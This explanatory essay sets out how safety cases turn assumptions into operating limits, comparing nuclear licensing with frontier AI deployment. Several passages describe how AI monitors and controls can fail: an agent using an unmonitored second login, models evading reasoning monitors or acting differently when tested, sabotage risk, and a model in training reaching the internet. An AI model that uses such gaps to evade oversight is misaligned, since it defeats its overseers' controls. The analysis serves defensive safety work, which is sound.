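# How safety-case assumptions about AI deployment reach operating procedures, and how they fail to

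## Safety cases, operating assumptions and operating procedures

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context of use. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms for decades, and since about 2024 researchers and companies have been adapting the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The definition most authors cite comes from a British military standard, Defence Standard 00-56. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes its requirement that the argument show the risk is tolerable "for a specific application in a specific operating environment". An argument that holds in one environment may not hold in another, so somebody has to keep the real environment as the argument describes it.

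The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Habli and colleagues recount that regulators were moving from detailed rules to goals, and left each operator to show how its own plant met them. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Habli and colleagues favour the method, but concede that industries adopt it because it seems sound, without conclusive evidence that it works.

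Safety engineers expect a safety case to last as long as the system does. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe the safety case as a document that engineers develop from the start of design to decommissioning, and they complain that work on AI concentrates on release. They call it "paper safety" when a safety case has degenerated into a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

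### The parts of the argument

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a guide from the British safety-engineering firm Adelard, gives "Unit testing is complete" as an example. Evidence is anything that establishes a fact relevant to the claim, such as test results, logs or a design review. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a rule that connects what people know or assume to the claim they are investigating. Context defines the terms and specifies the setting, including the system version, users and tools.

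An assumption is a claim that the writers of a safety case deliberately leave unsupported. The German research institute fortiss uses the phrase "intentionally unsubstantiated" in its machine-readable version of Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams. This is legitimate, because every argument has to stop somewhere. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) allows a finished argument to stop at evidence, at an assumption, or at a residual risk, which is a doubt that the writers have identified and accepted.

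Assumptions cause difficulty in practice mainly because they can depend on other parties and because they go out of date. Adelard notes in its guide to the notation that authors sometimes assume something because another party is dealing with it. For instance, an AI developer may assume that its customers will restrict who can use a model, but the customers may never have heard of the assumption. The *Glossary* from the British government's Government Project Delivery defines an assumption as an unknown that people take as fact for planning, and adds that it could change later.

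### A small argument about an AI agent

Suppose a company lets an AI agent maintain its customer database. (The company and its figures are invented.) The agent writes commands and runs them, and a few of the commands it could write would destroy records. Each command first goes to a gateway, which holds it for 15 minutes. A second model, the monitor, reads the command and sends an alert if it looks destructive. The person on duty can then cancel the command. If nobody cancels it, it runs.

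The company's claim is that these controls stop at least 98 of every 100 destructive commands the agent issues. For evidence, its engineers planted 1,000 destructive commands among ordinary ones, and the monitor flagged 990. The argument is that a destructive command stops when it passes through the gateway, the monitor flags it, and a person cancels it in time. So

share stopped = *c* × *d* × *r*

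where *c* is the share of destructive commands that pass through the gateway, *d* is the share of those that the monitor flags, and *r* is the share of flagged commands that somebody cancels within 15 minutes. The test gives *d* = 0.99 (ignoring sampling error). If *c* is 1 and *r* is at least 0.99, the product is at least 0.98 and the claim follows.

But the company assumed the values of *c* and *r* without measuring them. Suppose a colleague gives the agent a second login for a reporting job, which connects straight to the database, and a fifth of the agent's commands start to go through it. With *c* at 0.8, the controls stop about 78 in 100 destructive commands and 22 get through, compared with the two allowed by the claim. If the company closes the second route but leaves weekends unstaffed, about 30 get through.

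The test result is still correct. The engineers could rerun the test and get 990 out of 1,000 every time, because it measures *d* and the problem is in *c* or *r*. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the supporting claims, together with a "side-claim" that states when the step is valid, should deductively entail the claim above them. Here the side-claim is that the three factors cover everything that has to go right. Without the assumption that *c* is 1, the remaining premises can all be true while the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid. More testing of the monitor cannot fix this. The figure of 78 may well be too high, because it assumes that destructive commands split between the two routes in the same proportion as ordinary ones. It would be lower if an agent favoured the unwatched route.

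The example rests on three assumptions. The first, about the system, is that the agent and monitor in service are the versions the engineers tested. Lee and colleagues point out that this assumption easily fails when an application depends on another company's model, because the supplier may update the model without notice. The second, about the surroundings, is that the gateway is the only route to the database. The third, about people, is that somebody reads the alert, understands it and cancels the command within 15 minutes.

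These labels depend on where an author draws the edge of the system. Habli and colleagues count the human operators as part of it. The distinction is still useful because it usually determines who will first find out that an assumption has failed: the engineer who installs updates, the administrator who hands out logins, or the manager who draws up the shifts. Assumptions about people are also the easiest to satisfy on paper but not in practice. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots that act in the physical world, warns that an emergency button gives little protection if the operator lacks the information, training, physical access or time to use it.

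All three are operating assumptions, conditions of use that must hold for the safety case's conclusion to follow. The company also assumed that its 1,000 planted commands resembled the ones a misbehaving agent would write. That may be the weakest point in the argument, but it is not an operating assumption, because it depends on the people who design the tests and not on the staff on shift.

### What operations staff do

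Operations is the work of keeping a system running properly once people depend on it. Monitoring is the continuous part of that work, in which software collects readings from the live system, compares them with thresholds and sends an alert when a reading crosses one. Monitoring coverage, *c* in the example, is the share of relevant activity that a monitor examines. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists several ways monitoring can fail: incomplete coverage, stale information, wrong thresholds, outages and alert overload, in which staff receive too many alerts to attend to the important ones.

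Someone has to receive each alert, so on-call teams keep a rota under which one named person is responsible at any hour. That person must answer within a set number of minutes, and if they don't, the alert usually goes to the next person on the list. OpenAI gave an example from September 2026, when a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured DNS service (DNS translates domain names into network addresses). Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, by the company's account, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

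A runbook sets out the steps to follow when a given alert or failure occurs. It is written for whoever answers the alert, who may be half asleep and may not have built the system. The steps might be to disable the agent's second login, switch the agent to read-only access, ring the head of the database team, and restore nothing until she agrees. The trigger is the reading or event, agreed in advance, that starts these steps. Read-only access is the safe state in this example, the reduced mode that limits harm while people work out what happened. A good runbook also covers the case where nobody is sure. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects its teams to pause the affected activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Developers rarely publish their runbooks, so outsiders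 tend to learn of a rule like this one without seeing the steps that carry it out.

Incident response begins when an alert turns out to be real. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists the steps in order: stabilise the situation and protect people, preserve the evidence, find the technical and organisational causes, correct them, and check the correction before returning the system to service. A safety case can help with this work. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written for the UK's AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues imagine that somebody has posted a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) on social media. A team then consults the safety case from the model's release to decide whether the existing safeguards are enough.

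Change control is the review that a modification must pass before it takes effect. In its simplest form, someone asks which safety claims depend on what the team is about to change. The second login in the example is the kind of change that goes unreviewed, because the colleague who created it was thinking about a report, not safety. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that a safety claim "can lapse without an obvious failure", and the changes it lists for review include software dependencies, cloud services, new users and new tasks as well as new models.

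### Six steps from the page to the night shift

An operating assumption constrains nobody until people have done six things with it. The table follows the gateway assumption through them.

| Step | For the gateway assumption | What happens if people skip it |
|---|---|---|
| State it | The safety case records that the agent reaches the database only through the gateway | Reviewers cannot challenge it and operators never hear of it |
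| Make it measurable | Agent logins that bypass the gateway: none allowed | Staff can argue about whether it still holds |
| Give it an owner | The head of the database team answers for it | Each team supposes that another is watching |
| Monitor it | Every five minutes a script compares the database's login record with the gateway's | The company learns of the breach from the damage |
| Tie it to a response | Any bypass suspends the agent's access and alerts the person on call | The alert arrives and nobody knows what to do |
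| Review it after change | No new login for the agent without the owner's agreement | The assumption lapses on an ordinary working day |

The second step turns the assumption into an operating limit, a measurable bound that operators must keep. Setting this limit is easy for the gateway but harder for the staff who respond to alerts. The company could time how long they take to acknowledge an alert, but they might acknowledge it quickly without understanding it, so the company would also need to run drills.

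*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives nearly the same list. For every monitored condition, it asks for the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and the authority who resolves the event. The deadline is easy to overlook, but in the invented company a held command runs after 15 minutes, so a monitor that takes 20 minutes to raise an alert is too late to stop the command, however accurate the monitor is.

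### Safety cases under other names

Few AI documents are called safety cases. Much of the published work consists of "sketches" and "templates", and Buhl and her co-authors at the AI Security Institute state that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. Companies have instead published safety frameworks, which are policies covering all of a developer's frontier models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a safety case, by contrast, concerns one system and must justify the framework as well as show that the developer followed it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, rules out deploying a model of "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice. A safety case would have to show why leadership's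 decision was right.

Other documents do part of that job. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company records its risk assessments in a Safety and Security Model Report, known in California law as a transparency report, and publishes details in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's launch. It also commits to recording why it finds a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. Each of these is a condition in which an operating assumption fails. The public text does not list the conditions or give any of them a measured limit or an owner. OpenAI promises to reassess the risks and update the report if something undermines the justification. It has a separate plan for incidents, but the framework does not explain how a failed assumption would trigger that plan. Internal documents may well explain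 this, but outsiders cannot check.

A safety case is also called an "affirmative case". *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes one developer's commitment to write a case that identifies the risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the developer has reduced them to acceptable levels. Such a commitment can still leave the assumptions unstated. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave half marks on this point to a framework that acknowledged that safety cases need many assumptions but did not specify them.

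OpenAI began using the term "safety case" for its own practice in the autumn of 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Under its proposals, senior managers would answer for both the safety case and any incident response, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out. By November, OpenAI was writing in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that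 it had "introduced new processes such as safety cases". That post describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release, which would cover deployment, though this is OpenAI's description of its own practice.

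## How physical plants turn assumptions into operating limits

Nuclear regulators publish the conditions they attach to licences, along with templates for the limits that control rooms work to. An outsider can therefore trace an assumption from the accident analysis to the operating instructions, which is rarely possible with an AI developer. British licences require each operator to work out its own limits and justify them. American rules go further by specifying which assumptions must become limits.

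### British licence conditions

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses British nuclear sites, attaches 36 standard conditions to each licence. Condition 23, in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), requires the company holding the licence to write a safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The safety case must demonstrate that the operation is safe and identify "the conditions and limits necessary in the interests of safety". The licence calls these operating rules, though ONR acknowledges in guidance for its inspectors that companies use other names for them.

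Condition 24 requires staff to follow written instructions for every such operation, and those instructions must include whatever is needed to implement the operating rules. They work like a runbook, but cover normal operation as well as emergencies. A licensee that identifies a limit but never writes the instructions needed to stay within it has breached its licence.

Condition 26 of the licence forbids any operation that may affect safety unless suitably qualified people, appointed by the licensee for the purpose, control and supervise it. A supervisor who notices a sign that the plant may be unsafe must tell the licensee at once, and the licensee must act, investigate and report. For maintenance, Condition 28 requires the licensee to keep a schedule of tests and inspections for each plant, and a qualified person must sign and date a report on each one. The licensee needs ONR's agreement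 to leave a longer gap between tests than the schedule allows.

Condition 22, on change control, requires the licensee to classify each modification by its importance to safety and document why it is safe. ONR can require its own consent before the licensee moves from one stage of the work to the next, and it can order the work to stop. Under the licence, modifications include changes to a process or to the safety case itself. Condition 36 adds a similar review for changes to the organisation and its resources. Under a condition like this, the manager in the database example would have had to justify leaving the weekend shifts empty before doing so.

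The licence conditions contain no reactor temperatures or pressures. They repeatedly require the licensee to "make and implement adequate arrangements", and ONR judges what is adequate. This lets the people who know the plant set its limits, but a reader of the licence alone cannot tell whether those limits are any good. ONR can require a licensee to submit its operating rules for approval, and the licensee cannot change approved rules without permission. Under condition 31, ONR can also order the licensee to shut down any plant on the site and forbid a restart without its consent.

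### American technical specifications

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls a reactor's operating limits technical specifications. *Technical specifications* (10 CFR 50.36), the governing federal rule, requires a company that applies to run a reactor to propose these limits and summarise the reason for each. The company must derive the limits from its safety analysis report, which covers how the plant would behave in a range of accidents. The reasons are not part of the specifications, so they do not bind the operators, but an engineer who later wants to change a limit can use them to find out what it is for.

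Sometimes the operating limit is a number copied from the analysis. In an example from an NRC description of the process, the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, and the specification sets the limit at the same value. The NRC then attaches the approved specifications to the plant's licence.

The rule specifies which assumptions the company must turn into limits. It requires a limit for any operating assumption that serves as an "initial condition" of an analysed accident that threatens a barrier against radioactive release. It also requires limits for the equipment that the analysis relies on to control the accident, and for the control-room instruments that detect serious deterioration in the reactor's cooling circuit. Equipment also needs a limit if operating experience or a probabilistic risk assessment has shown it to be significant to public safety,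 which lets the NRC add what the original analysis missed. If a licence designates no technical specifications, the entire safety analysis report counts as the specifications, and the company must treat all of it as binding.

The specifications give operators several chances to stop before damage occurs. A safety limit protects the physical barriers that hold in radioactive material. If the reactor exceeds one, operators must shut it down and cannot restart it until the NRC authorises them to. Automatic protection must be set to correct the problem before the reactor reaches the safety limit. The "limiting condition for operation" applies earlier still, and is the lowest level of equipment performance at which the plant may run normally. When equipment falls below that level, operators must shut the reactor down or follow a remedy written in the specifications. Part 53, a newer set of licensing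 rules, repeats this arrangement almost word for word, according to the eCFR.

### A broken diesel generator

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so the pumps that cool it still need electricity. They normally draw it from the grid, and each plant keeps diesel generators in case the grid fails. Entry 3.8.1 in the 2021 revision of the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* for Westinghouse-designed plants covers these supplies. The specifications are a template, with some values in brackets for each plant to replace, and they bind a plant only once the NRC has written them into its licence.

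The entry requires two working circuits from the grid and two working diesel generators whenever the reactor is running, starting up, or shut down but still hot. Suppose the operators discover at 08:00 on a Monday that one of the diesels will not start. The table lists their deadlines, using the template's values.

| Deadline | What the operators must do | What this protects |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00, then every eight hours | Check that the grid circuits are correctly connected and live | The assumption that a reliable source of power remains |
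| Four hours after they find a second fault of the kind described | If safety equipment on the healthy diesel's side has failed, treat its twin on the broken diesel's side as out of service too | The assumption that a grid failure cannot disable both copies |
| Tuesday 08:00 | Establish that the other diesel does not share the fault, or start it to find out | The assumption that the diesels fail independently |
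| Thursday 08:00 | Repair the diesel | The assumption that the plant can survive a grid failure and one further fault |
| Thursday 14:00, if the repair is late | Have the reactor shut down, though still hot | The analysis no longer supports running it |
| Thursday 20:00, if the repair is late | Have the reactor in a cooler shutdown state | As above |

NRC's *AC Sources* (2001) gives the reasons in its explanation of the equivalent entry for plants designed by Babcock & Wilcox. The accident analysis assumes that the plant loses either all power from the grid or all power from its own generators, and also suffers the worst single failure. Even then, one of the plant's two sets of safety equipment must have power. The plant meets this requirement when both diesel generators work, because if the grid fails and one diesel doesn't start, the other can carry the load. If one diesel is already out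 of service, the same two events leave the plant with no power for its pumps except from its batteries.

For up to 72 hours, then, the plant runs in a condition that its own analysis does not cover. The NRC knows this. It accepts the gap because the remaining supplies can still do the job, because repairs take time, and because an accident is unlikely in so short a period. A rough calculation shows how much depends on the length of the period:

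chance of losing all power ≈ *f* × *t* × *q*

where *f* is how often the plant loses the grid, *t* is how long the diesel is out of service, and *q* is the chance that the other diesel fails to start. Suppose the plant loses the grid once in 20 years and a diesel fails once in 100 attempts (both figures are invented). Over 72 hours, the chance is about 1 in 240,000. If the operators left the diesel broken for a year, it would be about 1 in 2,000. The Tuesday deadline matters just as much. If contaminated fuel stopped the first diesel and the second draws on the same supply, *q* could be close to 1, and the chance over 72 hours would rise to about 1 in 2,400.

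The NRC's explanation takes the 72 hours from an earlier regulatory guide and contains no calculation like this. The number looks like an engineering judgement that everyone has agreed to treat as a hard limit. Under the 2021 template, a plant can instead work to a different deadline through a "Risk Informed Completion Time Program".

Operators have less time as the plant loses more of its power supplies. They have 24 hours if both grid circuits are out, 12 if one circuit and one diesel generator are out, and two if both diesel generators are out. If three supplies fail, they must immediately follow the general provision for shutting down.

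Deadlines also depend on how difficult and risky it is to reach the safe state. Another limit in the template requires at least 23 feet of water above the spent fuel in its storage pool while staff are moving fuel. If the level is too low, they must stop moving fuel immediately. Stopping a crane is easy, but shutting down a reactor puts the plant through changes in temperature and pressure that carry some risk. The NRC gives this risk as a reason for allowing operators time to make repairs before they shut down.

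Even a limit this detailed can have a loophole, and the NRC's 2001 text describes one. A diesel fails, and shortly before its 72 hours run out, a grid circuit fails too. The staff repair the diesel, which leaves them a fresh 72 hours for the circuit. Then the diesel fails again just before they restore the circuit. A plant could meet every individual deadline this way and still go nine days without all its supplies working at once. The 2001 entry closed the loophole with an overall cap of six days. The Westinghouse entry of 2021 has no such cap.

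### The tests behind the limit

A standby generator is idle most of the time, so staff have to test it to know whether the assumption still holds. The template sets out 20 tests for the power supplies. Every 31 days, staff start each diesel, check its voltage and frequency, and run it under load for at least an hour. Every 184 days, they check that it reaches the right voltage and frequency within 10 seconds of starting. This limit comes from the design, which requires a diesel to start and connect within 10 seconds of a power failure so that the safety equipment can come back on in sequence over the next minute. The monthly start must meet the same limit unless the plant uses a gentler start recommended by the manufacturer, in which the engine idles and speeds up gradually. A diesel that needed 40 seconds could pass this gentler monthly test and still be too slow for the accident in the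 analysis.

The less frequent tests more closely resemble the accident. Every 18 months, staff simulate a loss of grid power and confirm that the diesels start and pick up their loads without help. Every 10 years, they start both diesels together, which could reveal a fault that doesn't appear when each starts alone. As with the deadlines, a plant can replace the fixed intervals with its own, set under an approved programme.

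The template also sets limits for whatever the diesels depend on. The plant must hold seven days' fuel for each of them. If the stock falls below seven days but stays above six, staff have 48 hours to top it up. If it falls further, they must declare the diesel inoperable, and the 72-hour clock starts even if the engine still runs. The clock depends on somebody making that declaration. The NRC's *Operability Guidance* explains how to judge whether equipment and its supporting systems still comply with the specifications.

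### Changes without prior approval

A plant changes too often for the NRC to approve every new valve, so another rule, 10 CFR 50.59, lets a company make some changes without NRC approval. The eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* allows this only if the change leaves the technical specifications untouched and passes eight tests. For instance, the company must apply for a licence amendment if the change would increase the frequency of an analysed accident by more than a minimal amount, or make possible a type of accident that nobody has analysed.

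Besides hardware, the rule covers procedures, including "assumed operator actions and response times". For example, a safety analysis might rely on an operator opening a certain valve by hand within 10 minutes. If managers wanted to move the valve's controls to another building, the equipment would be no less reliable, but the operator would have to walk there. Engineers would have to ask whether 10 minutes was still realistic before anyone moved the controls.

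The obvious weakness is that the company applies the eight tests to its own proposal. It must keep a written record of its reasoning, but it only has to send the NRC a brief description and a summary, at least every 24 months. The word "minimal" is also open to interpretation. The older rule required approval for any change that involved an "unreviewed safety question" (NRC 1999). The Commission directed its staff to write a new version that would allow minimal increases in risk.

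The rule also requires engineers to compare each change with the plant as earlier changes have left it, so that they don't assess an outdated version. Under the rule's wording, though, a company could make 10 changes in a row that each add minimal risk, and every one might pass. Condition 15 of the British conditions partly guards against this by requiring the licensee to reassess its safety cases periodically as a whole.

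### Two lapses

A regulator can relax a limit even when it has legal force. In January 2001, a diesel generator was out of service at Hope Creek, a nuclear plant in New Jersey. According to the NRC's *NOED-01-1-001* (2001), a letter to the plant's owner, the company told the NRC that the time allowed for the outage would run out at 02:00 on 11 January and that the plant would then have to reach hot shutdown by 14:00. The company asked for another 48 hours, and the NRC agreed by telephone on 10 January.

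The NRC calls this enforcement discretion. According to NRC staff guidance, when the agency grants a request, "it is recognized that the operating license will be violated". Granting one can be reasonable, because a forced shutdown has its own risks and insisting on one would make little sense if a repair needed only a few more hours. The guidance also requires staff to consider penalties for whatever caused the problem, and a later NRC manual, *Notices of Enforcement Discretion*, limits the process to unanticipated and temporary breaches. However, an operator who knows that extensions are available has less reason to hurry.

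Hope Creek's limit constrained the company, even though the reactor kept running past the original deadline. The limit was part of the licence, so the company had to shut the reactor down by the deadline or ask the regulator for more time. The regulator, which had no commercial interest in keeping the reactor running, approved the delay in writing and set a new end time. Without a legally binding deadline, the company could have treated the broken diesel as a maintenance problem and handled it as it liked.

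In 2024, NRC inspectors found the other lapse in an American plant's fast-start test of a diesel generator. The specification required the diesel to start within a set time, but staff had not used the instruments needed to verify that time. They could have run the test on schedule for years without learning whether the diesel was fast enough. The inspectors recorded a violation and rated it "Green", their lowest level of significance. The finding does not show that the diesel was slow.

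The company had a legal limit and a written procedure, but neither prevented the mistake. An outsider found it by comparing the procedure with the specification, which required a particular start time. If the specification had required only a prompt start, the inspectors would have had much less to object to.

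## What AI safety cases assume about deployment

The inspectors who faulted the diesel test compared it with a specification. An outsider checking an AI company has to reconstruct the specification first, because developers tend to mention conditions of use in passing, while making claims about something else.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to help much with cyberattacks. The template is a proof of concept and does not bind any company. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* covers the harm that a real model, Claude Opus 4.6, might do by acting on its own. OpenAI published two related documents in 2026, guidelines for reinforcement-learning runs in September and a post on safety reviews in November.

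These texts contain seven kinds of operating assumptions: which version and configuration of the model is running, who can use it and with which tools, how isolated it is, how much of its activity the developer monitors, how fast people respond, how the developer trained it, and how much harm outsiders can do with it.

### Inability and what replaces it

Goemans and colleagues distinguish three ways to argue that a model won't do some harmful thing. The developer can argue inability (the model could not do it even without safeguards), control (it could not do it given the safeguards) or trustworthiness (it could, but it consistently behaves well). An inability argument depends least on operations staff. If a model cannot find software flaws, weekend staffing matters much less. Buhl and colleagues used an inability argument in their 2024 sketch of a safety case. They described a very permissive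 setting, with widespread deployment and many users free to ask for anything.

It is now hard to argue that the strongest models lack dangerous capabilities, at least on cyber risk. In August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, Help Net Security reported. The developer of such a model has to argue that its controls would prevent harm, that the model can be trusted, or both, and staff have to keep every control working. Safety cases therefore depend on more assumptions about operations as models improve.

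Even the inability template makes assumptions about deployment, but a search for the word "assumption" would not find them. Goemans and colleagues explicitly leave three claims as unsupported assumptions, all about whether the analysis is complete. One is that conventional and novel cyberattacks together make up all cyberattacks, which is true by definition. The conditions that staff would have to maintain appear instead as evidence the developer must supply: monitoring for new kinds of attack, a protocol for revising the safety case, and another for taking the model offline quickly.

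### Which model is running

A safety test covers one version of a model in one configuration. Anthropic claims that it found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals in Opus 4.6, and that the model was unable to undermine the assessment that produced this finding. It supports the second claim partly by citing the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. The argument that Opus 4.6 is trustworthy therefore relies partly on an inability argument, which Anthropic would have to make again for a more reliable successor.

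Variants of one model need separate treatment too. In a broader risk report, Anthropic gives separate alignment assessments for a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals and for Claude Gov, a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Operations staff then have to make sure that each customer gets the intended variant. If a routing error sent ordinary customers to the version that refuses less, both assessments would still be accurate, but the safety argument for those customers would no longer hold.

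An assessment also needs a limit on how long it remains valid. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, examined an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its conclusion of very low risk also applied to future models "within a specified scope of applicability". This works as an expiry condition, because a model outside the scope needs a new argument. The weak point is presumably that the developer itself judges whether a model is in scope, as in the American rule on reactor changes. OpenAI is more cautious about carrying conclusions forward, and warns in *How we measure alignment* that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

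OpenAI has also built something like a licence condition. In November 2026 it announced Control Room, a system that tracks the jobs on its research computers and can cut them off. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that OpenAI requires researchers to link every job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case. Each job gets an identity number, and before the model produces any output, the software that runs it checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If Control Room fails, no job gets any output.

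This ties a document to a machine more tightly than anything else in these texts. However, a job can keep its authorisation and approved safety case after the case's assumptions stop holding. If the safety case assumes that a server has no route to the internet and an engineer later opens one, the job still has its number and its approved case, so Control Room lets it run until a person or a monitor orders a stop. The requirement also applies only to research, and OpenAI has other means of taking down the models it serves to customers. No one outside OpenAI has published a check of the system, and CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has disclosed no independent results and no figures on how often it has used Control Room to end a job.

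### Access, tools and isolation

In the safety reviews in its November post, OpenAI separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and it relies on different protections at each stage.

In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation. It runs models in sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a program can touch) inside virtual machines, and cuts the whole computer cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models then try to get out, so that engineers can find the gaps. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* justifies these measures on the grounds that a model in development may not have finished its safety and alignment training, so nobody can count on it to behave.

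The model loses much of its isolation when employees start to use it. Staff can then give it access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post. OpenAI therefore depends more on the model's alignment, on safeguards in the surrounding system and on live monitoring. In the review between research and internal deployment, the company has to approve a different set of assumptions before it has seen much of how the model behaves with real access.

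OpenAI says it evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for "the model's capabilities and access", so access is a stated condition of approval. But the reviews happen between stages, and access can grow within a stage. An employee who connects a model already in internal use to the payroll system has widened its access without moving it to a new stage. The second login in the database example raised the same problem. OpenAI may well have a separate procedure for such changes, but reviews between stages would not catch them by themselves.

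Goemans and colleagues also want the deployment context spelled out, including whether the developer releases the model in steps or everywhere at once, and whether users reach it through the developer's servers or download it. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers but cannot recall copies that people have downloaded and passed on. An expiry condition is therefore nearly useless for a downloadable model, because by the time anyone notices that an assumption has failed, there is no effective way to act on it. Goemans and colleagues conclude that the safety case for such a model needs more foresight at the start.

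The developer does not control some of the relevant access, even when the model stays on its servers. The pathways to harm in Anthropic's broader report include sabotage of research at other well-resourced AI developers and of decisions within major governments. Anthropic does not run those organizations, so if the report's conclusion depends at all on a ministry's officials checking the model's advice, only someone at the ministry can ensure that they keep doing so.

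### Monitoring and response

OpenAI has described its monitoring coverage several times since the summer of 2026. In August, Help Net Security reported a monitoring rule that applied to all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The rule also applied to all use of Astra with tools. Business Today later reported that monitoring covered all frontier reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations, plus internal use of the coding agent Codex. By November, OpenAI claimed to monitor "most internal and external deployment settings", including every internal deployment that uses tools.

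Coverage has probably widened, but these statements can't be compared directly because each counts something different. "Most" is the hardest to interpret. If a company monitors nine of its ten deployment settings and the tenth carries half the traffic, it monitors most settings but only half the activity.

How well the monitors work also depends on the model they watch. OpenAI calls this monitorability. A model that writes "I will cheat here" in its reasoning is easier to catch than one that cheats without mentioning it. The detection rate (*d* in the database example) can therefore fall when a new model puts less of its thinking into words, even if the monitor hasn't changed. OpenAI says it evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment.

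For claims about response, the 2024 template by Goemans and colleagues lists "defeaters", reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence for it. One is that harm from a new kind of attack could arrive faster than the people monitoring for it can notice and react. Another is that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down or withdraw it from sale. Goemans and colleagues leave both for a full safety case to solve.

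Even a technically perfect emergency protocol can depend on an executive who is willing to lose revenue. The automatic pause in OpenAI's September guidelines partly removes that dependence for training, because no executive has to decide to pause. But the guidelines do not cover models with paying customers, where the incentive to avoid a pause is strongest.

### How the developer trained the model

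Facts about training become operating assumptions because later safeguards rely on them and because developers keep training. This is true even though nothing that happens during operation can change whether the developer rewarded a certain behaviour in the past.

OpenAI advises that automated graders, the programs that score a model's work during training, should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. The Indian Express explains that this is meant to stop models from learning to evade monitors that read the reasoning. Months later, the argument for letting employees use the model may rely partly on those monitors, and so assume that no grader saw the reasoning. If one team ran extra training in the meantime and let a grader see it, the monitors could become less reliable, and the staff who watch the alerts would have no reason to suspect it. To keep the assumption true, the developer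 would have to store a record of each training run with the model and check it before every release.

In the same guidelines, OpenAI suggests that developers track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block a run. The Indian Express gives no value for these thresholds. Tracking this is sensible because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every review.

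OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* examines how well test results carry over to production. It reports on models that often engage in "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were behaving well because they were being tested. Models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in production. This is mildly reassuring and supports using the test to rank models, but not using its misbehaviour rate to predict the rate customers will see.

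Internal use also differs from external use. OpenAI acknowledges that its observations of internal use reflect how its own researchers work and may not generalise to other settings. A review that approves public release partly because a model behaved well inside the company therefore assumes that customers' tasks, which change all the time, are similar enough to researchers' tasks.

### What outsiders can do with it

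In the 2024 template, the developer tries to show that a model cannot raise a "technical non-expert" to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" in finding or exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Evaluators give the model capture-the-flag exercises, which require breaking into a system to find a hidden string of text. They then compare the model's score with scores that represent people at each skill level.

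This works only if the evaluators got about as much out of the model as an attacker would. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and it includes careful prompting, giving the model tools such as a web browser, and training it further on examples. In an invented example, apprentices solve 20 exercises out of 50 and the model solves 14 with the best tools available at release, so the claim holds. Eight months later, a hobbyist publishes new agent software that lets the same model solve 22. The developer has changed nothing and its test was sound when it was run, but the safety case's claim is now false.

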